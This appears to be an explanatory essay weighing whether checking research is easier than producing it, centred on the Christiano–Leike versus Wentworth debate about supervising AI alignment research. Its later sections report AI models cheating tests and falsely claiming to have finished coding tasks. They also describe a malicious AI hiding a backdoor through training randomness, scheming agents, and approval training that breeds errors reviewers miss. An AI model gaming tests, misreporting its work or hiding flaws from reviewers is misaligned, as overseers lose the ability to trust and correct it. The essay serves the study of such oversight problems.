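# Whether finding errors in research is easier than producing research

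## What producing, checking and confirming a research claim involve

Scientists rely on other people to check their work. Referees read a paper before a journal publishes it, and occasionally a stranger redoes the calculation years later. This is practical if, as most scientists assume, finding a mistake in research takes less work than doing the research. People who hope to supervise research done by AI make the same assumption. They expect that a person, or an AI system that the person trusts, can check what a more capable system produces without being able to produce it. There is now a lot of this research to check. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at once. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) report in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that only about 42% of the main results came with a formal proof, which is written in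 a language that lets a program check every step.

Researchers disagree about whether finding errors in research is easier than producing it. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, and some arises because people use "checking" and "easier" to mean several things.

### One paper, three activities

In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper on public debt and economic growth that influenced financial policy in Europe. Producing its central claim meant choosing a question, gathering figures for 20 countries, deciding how to average them, calculating the results in a spreadsheet and writing them up. The producer is the person or AI system that does this kind of work.

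Three years later Thomas Herndon, a PhD student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to replicate the paper for a class assignment. He found that a key calculation included only 15 of the 20 countries, according to Nature Careers' *Cash for catching scientific errors* (August 2024). Herndon was the checker, meaning the person or AI system that looks for errors in the producer's work.

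The next step was confirming, which means deciding whether the reported error was real. This took little effort here because Herndon could point to the place in the spreadsheet, and Reinhart and Rogoff, who had supplied their data, admitted the mistake. They still maintain that their overall conclusion is sound, so confirming an error does not settle how much it matters.

Confirming a reported error can take more work than looking up a fact. For *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built an AI checker on OpenAI's GPT-5 model, ran it on published AI papers and examined a sample of its reports by hand. One report concerned a paper that gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs when it holds about 0.3 million, which anyone can confirm by looking up the dataset. Another concerned a proof that treated two graphs as matching node by node because they had the same overall summary.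 To confirm that this inference fails, a reader has to follow the proof and know exactly what the summary preserves.

Checking a paper has its own steps, which Ma (2026) lists in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*: identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, recover the stated and unstated assumptions, test whether the evidence supports the claims, judge whether the methods suit the question, and keep track of the limitations. The author had most of this in mind while writing but left much of it out of the text, so every reader who wants to check the paper has to reconstruct it. Ma's position paper does not estimate how much work this takes, but Herndon's case fits the description because he found the missing countries by trying to redo the result and could not have found them by reading the text.

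### Less work, less skill, less information

Checking can be easier than producing because it takes less work, meaning fewer hours or fewer steps of computation. Sudoku, an example in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), is the clean case. Solving a large grid can take enormous amounts of trial and error, while checking a filled-in grid means reading along the rows, columns and boxes. (Computer scientists study this difference under the name P versus NP.)

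Finding errors can also be easier because it takes less skill. This sometimes seems to be the case, as when a student doing coursework caught errors by two Harvard professors. But Ian Hussey, who helps run a University of Bern project that pays people to find errors in published psychology papers, told Nature Careers that his reviewers might need more technical knowledge than the authors, because they have to know how likely different kinds of error are. In interviews for *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), 19 of 29 practitioners said that proving software correct demands a lot of expertise, and one rated it many orders of magnitude harder than writing the software. Proof is a demanding kind of checking, though, because it has to cover everything the software might do. According to *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025), catching some ordinary false claims takes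 essentially the same expertise as producing the right answer.

The third possibility is that checking takes less information. It is easier to recognise Paris as the capital of France than to recall it, because the question already contains the answer. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained language models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to judge a proposed answer before they could supply one. With too little training data, a model could judge answers well above chance while producing almost no correct ones. Researchers use the term "generation–verification gap" for this kind of difference, in effort or skill, between producing a correct answer and telling whether a given answer is correct.

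Checking is even easier when the checker already has the right answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had language models grade answers to hard school-competition mathematics problems. They scored the graders by how far they agreed with the truth beyond what chance would give, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. A model with 671 billion parameters scored 0.72 when judging answers unaided, while one with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 when it had the correct answer to compare with.

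New research has no known correct answer to check against, and the checker usually starts with less information than the producer had. Hussey's project, ERROR, needs authors to share their data and code. By August 2024 its team had selected 134 papers but had author agreement for only 17. Some data no longer existed. The same check can therefore be easier in one way and harder in another. Rechecking numbers copied from a hundred articles takes more patience than skill, but it takes about as many hours as the copying did, and nobody can do it without a list of the articles.

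### Kinds of error

The work, skill and information needed to check research depend on the type of error. Most of the cases that researchers have studied fall into six types.

- Arithmetic: numbers in the paper do not agree with each other. The results give a speed-up of 2.25×, and the abstract gives 2.5×. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, uses this as an example of a planted error, a mistake that an experimenter puts into a paper on purpose.
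- Statistical: the test does not support the sentence. In another of Alharbi's examples, a method "significantly outperforms" its rival at p = 0.08, when the customary cut-off is 0.05.
- Code and data: the program or the dataset differs from what the authors describe. Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet is one case. A laboratory at Stanford had another, when outside researchers went through the code that it had shared with a preprint and found a mistake that distorted a basic behavioural measure.
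- Proof: a step does not follow. In a preprint that *K2-Horizon* (2026) includes in its test set, mathematicians conclude that a sequence of functions has a subsequence that converges, slopes included, from results that cover only the functions themselves.
- Concept: the study does not measure or test the thing its authors are writing about. Psychologists study self-restraint by asking people to respond to one signal and hold back at another. If the hold-back signal comes up too often, holding back takes no restraint.
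- Omission: the authors leave out something that a reader needs in order to judge the claim, such as how many patients dropped out of a trial.

A careful reader can catch the speed-up and p-value errors from the paper alone. Catching the spreadsheet and Stanford code errors requires the files, which referees seldom look at. More data would not fix the concept error. *Not Search, But Scan* (2026) counts among conceptual errors any design that could not identify the effect even with infinite data and perfect measurement. When a paper omits something, the checker has no passage to point to.

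### One error against none

A checker who finds one real error can stop, because one is enough to fault a paper. Showing that a paper has no errors requires checking everything in it correctly.

ERROR's first completed review shows the difference between finding errors and confirming that none remain. It examined a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel that included a survey of how other laboratories set up the hold-back task. Russell Poldrack of Stanford checked 10% of the articles in the survey. He found a coding mistake in a figure, some articles that Wessel had overlooked and some values that Wessel had copied wrongly, none of which changed the results. According to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, Wessel then had his trainees re-check every article, and they found more mistakes but also made new ones. Wessel calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had made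 the same error somewhere and never caught it. Nature Careers reports that a simulation he wrote gave a 96% chance that at least one error remains in the dataset after ERROR's review. These are probabilities of different events, but both are too high for anyone to call the dataset error-free, even though it is a simple table of copied values and had a willing author and an expert reviewer.

Software does not remove the difficulty. Eigner and colleagues distinguish the author's claim, the artefact that somebody runs (a script, a formal theorem, a simulation), and the verdict that the tool returns. A good tool makes the verdict reliable for the artefact, but it does not establish whether the artefact matches the claim. For example, a program that recomputed the average of the 15 countries selected in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet would have produced the same result.

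Hardly any paper would pass as free of error. Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported at least one mistake in 2,481 of 2,500 published AI papers. Some of those reports will be wrong, but people confirmed most of the ones they examined, and most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. Readers usually want to know whether a paper has an error that would change its conclusion. Ruling out such errors is easier than ruling out all errors, but it still requires checking everything the conclusion depends on. Someone who supervises an AI researcher and acts on its results has the same need. Finding a fault in one of its papers is useful, but the supervisor also has to know when to trust the others.

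### Recall, precision and false alarms

Recall, precision and false alarms describe how well a checker does. Recall is the share of all errors that the checker finds. Precision is the share of its reported errors that are real. A false alarm is a reported error that is not real.

Suppose a paper makes 200 claims and 4 of them are wrong. A checker catches 70% of wrong claims and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct ones. On average, it flags 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 wrong claims and 0.05 × 196 = 9.8 correct ones. Its precision, the share of flagged claims that are wrong, is 2.8 / 12.6, or about 22%.

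The 5% is easy to misread as a promise that 95% of the reports are right. It is a share of the correct claims, and correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. With p for the share of claims that are wrong, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate per correct claim, precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). Holding recall at 70% and changing the other two numbers gives:

| Wrong claims in 200 | False-alarm rate | Real finds | False alarms | Precision |
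|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 14 | 9 | 61% |
| 4 | 5% | 2.8 | 9.8 | 22% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.7 | 9.95 | 7% |
| 4 | 1% | 2.8 | 1.96 | 59% |

When research contains fewer errors, a larger share of the same checker's reports are false alarms. Each false alarm also takes someone time to investigate. At 20 minutes a report, investigating all the reports in the original example takes a little over four hours and, on average, catches 2.8 errors and leaves 1.2 in the paper. About 0.6% of the claims that the checker passes are wrong, down from 2% of all claims before checking. But if each error has an independent 70% chance of being found, the chance of finding all four is only 24%.

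Real checkers can have false-alarm rates well below 5%. In Bianchi and colleagues' study, people confirmed 263 of the checker's 316 reports, a precision of 83.2%. The other 53 were false alarms, spread over 60 papers. If such a paper makes about 200 checkable claims, the false-alarm rate is under half a percent. One reason is that the system uses a second model to discard doubtful reports. These results may overstate its accuracy somewhat, because the researchers judged the reports themselves and drew the 60 papers from those in which the checker had already flagged a potentially serious mistake.

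Recall is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real paper. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. Scoring is still complicated with planted errors. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) points out that, besides finding or missing the planted error, a checker may flag a correct step or find a real mistake that was already in the paper. Scoring against errors that authors later corrected has a similar problem. A reported error that matches no recorded correction counts as a false alarm even if it is real, so the measured number of false alarms is an upper limit, according to *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026).

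The table depends mainly on the share of claims that are wrong, which is the quantity researchers know least about. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a test with 100 planted errors, gives as its main limitation that nobody knows the mix of errors in real empirical papers. An experimenter who tells the checker that a paper contains an error removes that uncertainty, so the checker never has to judge whether the paper is sound.

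## The case that checking is easier than producing

The best-known defenders of this view are Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Christiano helped develop the technique of training language models on human ratings. Leike led alignment research at OpenAI and now works at Anthropic. Both hope to hand much of alignment research to AI systems and have people check the results. Christiano calls this checking "verification" and Leike calls it "evaluation".

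### What Christiano and Leike claim

Christiano wrote in 2022 that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubts that people could check the alignment research of a powerful AI. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it. It is easier to see that general relativity explains the known phenomena than to invent the theory, and easier to test a quantum computer than to build one.

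Some of Christiano's examples come with conditions. He says that judging a machine-learning paper often takes more than the paper contains, such as the code or an independent replication. Checking software is easier than writing it if the checker can run it and the programmer has explained it and written good tests. In these cases the producer has done part of the checker's work, but the ERROR project found that many authors don't do this. Christiano has less objective evidence for philosophy and forecasting, and he accepts that other people's intuitions differ.

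Leike told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that "evaluation is easier than generation" in many of the tasks that matter to people, and he counts alignment research among them. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four referees spending three hours each take 12 hours to review it. When the conference had two committees judge the same papers, they still agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% of the decisions about accepting the highest-rated papers.

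If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have agreed on 62.5% of them, so the 77% is less impressive than it sounds. Agreement is also a poor measure of how well committees find errors, because both can miss the same one. Leike claims only that judging is easier than producing when the task is to write a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and he calls the evaluation of academic research "notoriously difficult".

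He also considers what would follow if judging a solution were as hard as finding it. Somebody who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to solve it separately. Science doesn't work like that, so people must be able to judge at least some ideas that they could not have come up with. But they can also be convinced by bad ideas, and the argument doesn't show how often that happens.

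### Searching and checking

The usual explanation for the difference is that producers have to search and checkers don't. Suppose the task is to find numbers among 14, 23, 37, 41, 58, 66, 79 and 95 that add up to 201. Each number is either included or left out, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible selections. If somebody proposes 23, 41, 58 and 79, checking the answer takes three additions.

Each number added to the list doubles the number of selections to try but adds at most one addition to the check. With 100 numbers, trying every selection at a billion per second could take 40 trillion years, while checking an answer would take at most 99 additions. Faster methods exist, but if the numbers have many digits, the time every known method takes still grows exponentially with the length of the list.

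P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, though nobody has proved it. If they differ, no method can solve every case of the adding-up problem quickly. The same kind of gap protects internet traffic. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

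Research involves searching too. The producer works through hypotheses, designs and lines of proof that mostly fail, and the reader sees the one that worked. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) extends this explanation to creative writing, where a writer has to search a vast space of possible stories and a judge only has to rank the ones given.

It is unclear how much of this carries over from P and NP to research. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has debated the question with Christiano, objects in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so people who reason from it have assumed easy checking from the start. His example of a problem outside NP is deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Research questions seldom come with a routine check that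 everyone accepts and that gives a yes or no answer.

The adding-up problem also illustrates the difference between finding an error and confirming it. Suppose a paper falsely claims that no selection from the eight numbers adds up to 202. A reader who is shown 41, 66 and 95 can confirm the error with two additions, but somebody had to search for those three numbers. If the claim were true, there would be no such example to show, and nobody knows a short check that works for all claims of this kind. The mathematics therefore supports the belief that confirming a reported error is easier than finding one. It supports the belief that finding errors is easier than producing the work only when the producer has written out everything needed for a routine check, as in a formal proof, and ordinary papers leave much of that out.

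### Recognising good work

In Leike's everyday examples, people can judge things they couldn't do or make. Spectators who could never play professionally can tell who is playing well, and people who couldn't build a smartphone can tell which of two they prefer. He points out that nobody would watch a sport if they couldn't judge the play, but this makes popular sports a biased sample, since they are popular partly because they are easy to judge. He gives dietary supplements as a counterexample, because buyers can't tell without laboratory equipment whether a pill contains what its maker claims, and the market is full of bad ones. Research is similar when the flaw is in data or code that the reader doesn't have.

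People recognize errors most reliably when somebody has already pointed to them. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, imagines an AI system that writes a whole codebase, too large for a person to review properly. If a second system reports that a certain line does the wrong thing on a certain input, the person can check that claim by looking at the line. Confirming a reported bug this way is much less work than searching the codebase for bugs.

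### Many checkers, one error

Defenders of the view can argue that checking is easier even if no single checker is good at it. A producer has to get every important step right, but a paper can have many checkers, and only one of them has to notice a mistake. If each checker independently finds 30% of the errors, five checkers together find 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

Their false alarms add up as well. In the earlier example of a paper with 200 claims, 4 of them wrong, suppose each of five such checkers raises a false alarm on 5% of the correct claims. Together they find 3.3 of the 4 errors on average, but they also flag 44 correct claims. Confirming the reports at 20 minutes each takes about 16 hours. The calculation also assumes that the checkers miss errors independently, which is generous for AI checkers, since copies of one model will tend to miss the same errors.

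Christiano's argument depends on flaws being easy to confirm once someone has found them. He grants that a defender has a harder job than someone hiding a security flaw in software, because the flaw can be anywhere and the defender has to look everywhere. He proposes that AI systems search for flaws and people confirm them. He looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once somebody had pointed it out. He asked for examples where they could not. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. That seems right for research claims, which often can't be settled by a test. It is less convincing for software, where, as Christiano says, a sceptic can ask for the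 attack to be carried out.

### Sending it back

A checker who can't tell whether a piece of work is sound can return it and ask for work that is easier to judge. Christiano gives the example of someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is barely over six inches, confirming its height takes precise instruments, but the person can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, a checker who can't tell whether a program will ever stop can ask for one where the answer is obvious.

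Rejecting anything that can't be checked wastes some good work. Leike describes an AI system that writes code relying on its hunch that some number is prime, but can't give evidence for it. He says the checker should reject the code whether the hunch is right or the system is trying to slip in a bug. If the hunch was right, people lose a correct insight. Leike thinks this loss is bearable in alignment research, because replacing a rejected good proposal takes only computing time, while accepting a bad one could be disastrous.

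A checker who sends back doubtful work will still accept bad proposals that look fine, and repeated attempts give these more chances to get through. Suppose 1 proposal in 100 is good, and the checker accepts 90% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. Only 48% of the accepted proposals will be good. If the checker accepts just 0.1% of the bad ones, 90% of the accepted proposals will be good. Whether asking again works therefore depends on how often bad work fools the checker, which the checker may not know.

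### Easier is not the same as easy

In a 2024 post, Wentworth tried to trace his many disagreements with Christiano to a single difference. He thinks Christiano believes that checking solutions is generally easy, and so that delegating work is generally viable. This is a stronger belief than the slogan that verification is easier than generation. Wentworth thinks checking is generally hard. He believes that if he researched an object in his house in depth, such as his refrigerator, he would usually find it bad in ways he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. He expects AI systems' alignment research to be bad in the same way, because the people delegating it don't know what to look for.

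This summary comes from an opponent, and Wentworth presents it as a best guess that he didn't try to put in terms Christiano would use. Christiano did not reply to it. He had largely stopped discussing AI safety in public after joining the government, according to one reader, so his older writings may not match what he thinks now. Mark Xu, who had worked with him, wrote that the summary was "not a good characterization of Paul's views". According to Xu, Christiano doesn't think that checking is generally easy, and thinks hiring is difficult because it is hard to verify that someone is good at their job. Xu himself thinks that verification is typically easier than generation and that this matters for the risks from AI.

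Another commenter who sides with Christiano argued that hidden flaws in a refrigerator would count against the claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch were easier than noticing the flaws. This fits Christiano's remark in 2022 that recognising a good encryption scheme is easier than designing one, even though people often get it wrong. Wentworth objected that reviewing looks easy only because reviewers don't have to catch everything, and that few would dare to review if missing a problem meant a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either.

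Checking research can be easier than producing it and still be too hard to rely on. If a paper takes 1,000 hours to write and 300 hours to check thoroughly, checking is easier, but few people will do it. How good the checking has to be depends on its purpose. Christiano thinks delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. Wentworth replies that if people must check even one property of an AI system to survive, such as whether it is deceiving them, and they can't, then the ease of checking everything else doesn't help. Christiano's standard fits ordinary research, where a missed error usually does limited damage and can be corrected later, while Wentworth's fits a result that people will use to build the next, more powerful AI system.

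### Checkers with AI help

Leike separates two claims about alignment research. The strong one is that people can tell good proposals from bad, or at least never accept a bad one. In 2022 he called this unlikely, though he did not rule it out for the first AI systems able to do useful alignment research. His weaker claim is that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them.

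The 2023 talk describes how this would work in levels. On the first, people can judge the work unaided. On the second, they can judge it with an assistant trained only on tasks from the first level, as with the codebase and the bug reports. On the third, they use an assistant trained on the second, and so on. It is hard to know which level a task belongs to, and so when to trust the assistant, and Leike calls this a core open problem.

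Leike's early evidence came from an OpenAI experiment in which people looked for flaws in summaries, some of whom had critiques written by a language model. Those with critiques found 50% more flaws. Someone who finds two of ten flaws unaided would then find three, so the critiques helped but could still leave most flaws unfound. Leike notes that the task wasn't hard for people, and the experiment didn't compare evaluating with generating.

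He names cases where the principle may fail altogether. A malicious AI system could hide a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If people can't safely run a piece of code before reviewing it, rewriting it themselves might be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike is more optimistic about alignment than ever, but he reports little progress on supervising "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear right answer, after working on it for much of 2025. Automated alignment research is one of these tasks. He proposes to get around the problem by having AI systems try many things, filtering the findings, and asking the systems to replicate the most interesting ones many times. He also expects that people can read and understand what an AI researcher of about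 human ability is doing, because alignment research is their own field. He does not extend this to systems whose actions people no longer understand, and he expects many current methods to stop working as they do now for those systems.

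## The case that checking is not easier in general

Wentworth accepts that some things are easy to check but denies that this holds in general. He starts with the mathematics that people often cite against him.

### Writing a program that stops

He objects that the comparison with P and NP assumes easy checking from the start, since NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. He concludes that the mathematics supports only the claim that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

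He adds an example in which checking is harder than producing. Some computer programs finish and others run forever. It is easy to write one that finishes, such as a single instruction to print "hello". Telling whether somebody else's program will finish can be much harder. A few lines of code can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians believe that every even number above 2 is such a sum, but they have failed to prove it since 1742, so nobody knows for certain whether this program would ever stop.

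Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly, given the program's text and the input. Then someone could write a program D that takes a program's text and uses H to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text. D runs forever if H reports "stops", and stops if H reports "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H reports. H is wrong about D, so a program that is always correct can't exist.

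Most replies to Wentworth accept the theorem but dispute that it matters for checking somebody's work. One objection is that Turing's proof rules out a method that works on every program, but a checker faces a single program, which might still be easy to check. Trivial programs usually are, because a program without loops or recursion must stop. The objection is right about the theorem, but single cases can be hard too. Anyone can multiply two large primes, yet nobody knows a quick way to tell whether a given large number is the product of exactly two primes.

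In that case the producer could hand over the two primes, and the check would be quick. Similarly, someone who knows that a program stops can explain why, and the checker can reject any program whose explanation is too hard to follow. One commenter on Wentworth's post points out that if checkers may choose their own method, checking is never harder than producing, because a checker can ignore the explanation and redo the producer's work. But this applies only to checkers who could have done the work themselves, so it doesn't help a person supervising an AI system whose research they couldn't have done.

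As with the pile of sand, Christiano answered that the checker can send back anything too close to call. This deals with the halting example as long as the producer is willing to make the work easy to judge. Wentworth replied that the producer may instead be looking for work that fools the checker. Checkers also have no reason to send back bad work that they are sure is good, though a commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* thinks a good reviewer rarely makes this mistake.

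Errors can go unnoticed without any deceit. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the flaw. Once he pointed it out, others could see that he was right, as Christiano would expect. But until then the proof looked fine, so nobody would have thought to ask Kempe to try again.

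### When many answers are right

Even when checking is possible, it can be harder than producing. Chandak and colleagues explain this by the number of right answers a question has. If there is exactly one, producing it is at least as hard as checking, because anyone who can produce the answer can compare it with the one being checked. If there are many, the producer needs to find only one of them, while the checker has to be able to judge any answer given. They compare this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its edge may still be hard to trace exactly.

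One example uses graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. Two graphs have the same structure if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. It is easy to produce two graphs with different structures, for example by drawing one with three lines and one with four. But suppose a checker receives two graphs with 20 dots each and the same number of lines, and has to decide whether their structures differ. One relabelling is enough to prove that they are the same, but proving that they differ means ruling out all 2.4 quintillion relabellings. Good software can do this without trying most of them and handles most pairs quickly, but nobody has found a method that is sure to be fast on every pair.

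Checking gets hard when there are many right answers and no simple rule separates them from the wrong ones. Half of all whole numbers are odd, but odd numbers are easy to check because anyone can recognise one by its last digit. Research often has no such rule. There are many ways to write a sound paper on a topic, and a producer can stick to methods they understand, while the checker has to deal with whichever methods the author chose. Programmers make the same complaint about reviewing other people's code.

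Chandak and colleagues also had language models of several sizes answer exam questions and, separately, judge each listed option as true or false. The scores for answering and judging were close, and the smaller models were worse at judging. But a model got credit for judging only if it was right about every option. One of the two exams has ten options per question, and a model that was right about each option 95% of the time, independently, would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. So the result doesn't show that judging one answer is as hard as giving one.

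### Flaws nobody knows to look for

Wentworth says that most real-world problems, such as choosing the refrigerator that suits him best, are outside NP. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* objects that choosing a refrigerator isn't a problem in the mathematical sense. People can usually describe a procedure that would solve a hard mathematical problem given enough time, but nobody can describe one for finding the best refrigerator. This seems right, and it weakens both sides, because if research questions are more like choosing a refrigerator than like adding up numbers, neither P versus NP nor the halting problem is strong evidence about how hard they are to check.

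Wentworth's everyday argument doesn't depend on the mathematics. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* he describes getting a sore neck at his desk and only later realizing that the position of the screen made him hold his head at a bad angle. He could have checked the angle in seconds, but it didn't occur to him. Flaws that buyers don't notice don't affect what they buy, so manufacturers have no reason to pay to fix them.

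Wentworth thinks managers have the same problem when they hire experts or hand work to them. A manager who can't program can see whether a program runs, but may not know to ask whether other people can understand the code and change it later. He thinks most of the difficulty in most fields is knowing which questions to ask, so recognising expertise takes much the same expertise. In research, the flaws a reader doesn't think to look for would often be conceptual errors.

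Results don't always reveal who made a mistake either. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly, and that the company can't afford to test repeatedly. If each worker has a 1% chance of getting their part wrong, the product fails 63% of the time. When it does, the chance that any particular worker was at fault rises only from 1% to 1.6%. The company could investigate and find the faulty part, but that might be a large project itself.

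His research example is a paper claiming that a protein called FoxO controls inflammation after a type of skull surgery. A reader can look for signs of manipulated statistics or clumsily invented data, but the paper doesn't contain enough information to show whether the claim is true. Finding out would probably mean repeating the experiment, which saves little besides the work of coming up with the idea. Some checks take more work than the original research or invention. Another commenter lists inventions that seemed good but failed after huge investment, including zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil. People discovered what was wrong with them by building and selling them, sometimes for decades.

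The household examples are less convincing than the research one because, as one of Christiano's supporters objected, noticing a product's flaws may still be easier than building a better product. One commenter who reads up on popular products says he mostly learns about clever features he hadn't noticed, rather than flaws. Wentworth says his view can be tested, but that this would take a lot of work because somebody would have to research many different things in depth. Until then, both his list of household goods and Christiano's examples of easy checking are impressions.

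Wentworth claims that it is easy to buy work with some good properties that are easy to check, but that those properties seldom include everything the buyer needs. He says he does not claim that most important properties are hard to check.

### Convincing errors without sabotage

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute apply a similar argument to the research that Christiano and Leike hope to hand over to AI. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI agents helps people work out how to align the next. This research ends in a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden goal. If the probability is high enough, developers deploy the new agent, which then helps with research on its successor.

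Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agent isn't scheming, and they set aside sabotage and cases where the research obviously fails. They argue that the plan can still go wrong, because the research can be convincing but mistaken.

Bowkis and colleagues start from Leike's distinction between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, and fuzzy ones, which have no clear test of success. Fuzzy tasks can be easy to supervise. People can't say exactly what makes something a bus, but they reliably recognise one in a photograph. Bowkis and colleagues focus on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong. Adding reviewers doesn't help much, because they tend to make the same mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, although they had no good evidence for it.

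Alignment research has many such tasks because researchers can't directly measure what they care about. They want to know what an AI system would do if it could cause serious harm, but they can't safely put it in that position. Instead they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, and measurements of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge what the substitute implies about the real system. Even apparently routine work, such as probing a system for bad behaviour, requires judgement about which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what the system does.

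In most sciences, later work corrects errors of this kind, as when experiments eventually forced physicists to give up the aether. Bowkis and colleagues say that such correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, and that alignment researchers can't rely on it. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, developers may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

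Bowkis and colleagues cite some evidence that current AI systems produce bad work on hard tasks. Given impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. Testers caught these errors, so the figures don't show that such errors escape notice. Bowkis and colleagues agree that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but they expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to check.

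### Errors that survive checking

Bowkis and colleagues argue that an AI system's research mistakes would be harder to find than a person's. One reason they give is that agents may make mistakes no person would make, and reviewers won't be looking for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Another reason is that training on human approval selects for errors that people miss.

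In its simplest form, this selection doesn't need any training. Suppose a draft contains ten errors and a checker can recognise seven of them. The author fixes whatever the checker reports and resubmits until it reports nothing. The final version has three errors, none of which the checker can recognise. The paper is better than it was, but the clean report is no evidence that those three errors are absent. The checker's recall was 70% on the draft and is zero on the final version. Experiments that measure recall on fresh errors can therefore overstate what a checker will find in work the author has already revised using its reports.

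Training can make convincing errors more common. Suppose an AI system gets a hard question right 5% of the time, gives a wrong answer that the reviewer accepts 20% of the time, and gives an obviously wrong answer the other 75% of the time. The reviewer approves 25% of the answers, and a fifth of those are right, so an approved answer has a 20% chance of being right, compared with 5% for answers overall. Now suppose developers train the system on the reviewer's approval until it gives only answers that the reviewer accepts, in the same proportions as before. It is now right 20% of the time, but the other 80% of its answers contain errors that the reviewer misses, up from 20%. Because the reviewer approves every answer, approval no longer helps to tell which ones are right.

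Wentworth suspects that checking becomes hard whenever there is an adversary, perhaps only an implicit one. Selection can act as an adversary even when nobody is trying to deceive the checker.

Christiano has an answer for some kinds of work. He says that someone who tries as hard as possible to make computer hardware that people will think is useful will usually make useful hardware. Buyers can run it, so faking it is harder than building it, and selecting for approval mostly produces good work. The disagreement is about which kinds of research resemble hardware in this way. Proofs that a computer can check do, because a program rejects any invalid step. Bowkis and colleagues think fuzzy tasks don't, because a convincing wrong answer may be easier to produce than a right one. Christiano puts alignment research somewhere between mathematics and fields that depend on complicated judgements.

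### Ten sound papers and a wrong conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that a safety assessment can be wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. In their example, an agent writes ten papers, each with some evidence that the agent's successor isn't scheming. Together the papers are strong evidence if they are independent, but they can all be misleading if they rely on the same wrong theory of how AI agents behave.

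The mistake can be very large, depending on the numbers. Suppose that before reading the papers people think there is a 50% chance that the successor is scheming, and that each paper's result is three times as likely if it isn't. Ten independent results would multiply the odds against scheming by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and cut the chance of scheming to about 0.002%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers show nothing and the risk is still 50%. The overall risk is then at least 5%, roughly 3,000 times higher. A checker could find nothing wrong with any individual paper and still miss this mistake.

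Papers by AI agents may depend on each other more than papers by people, because copies of one model share the same training. Some of these dependencies are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique, but others aren't. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but if an agent chooses them, people have to trust its judgement.

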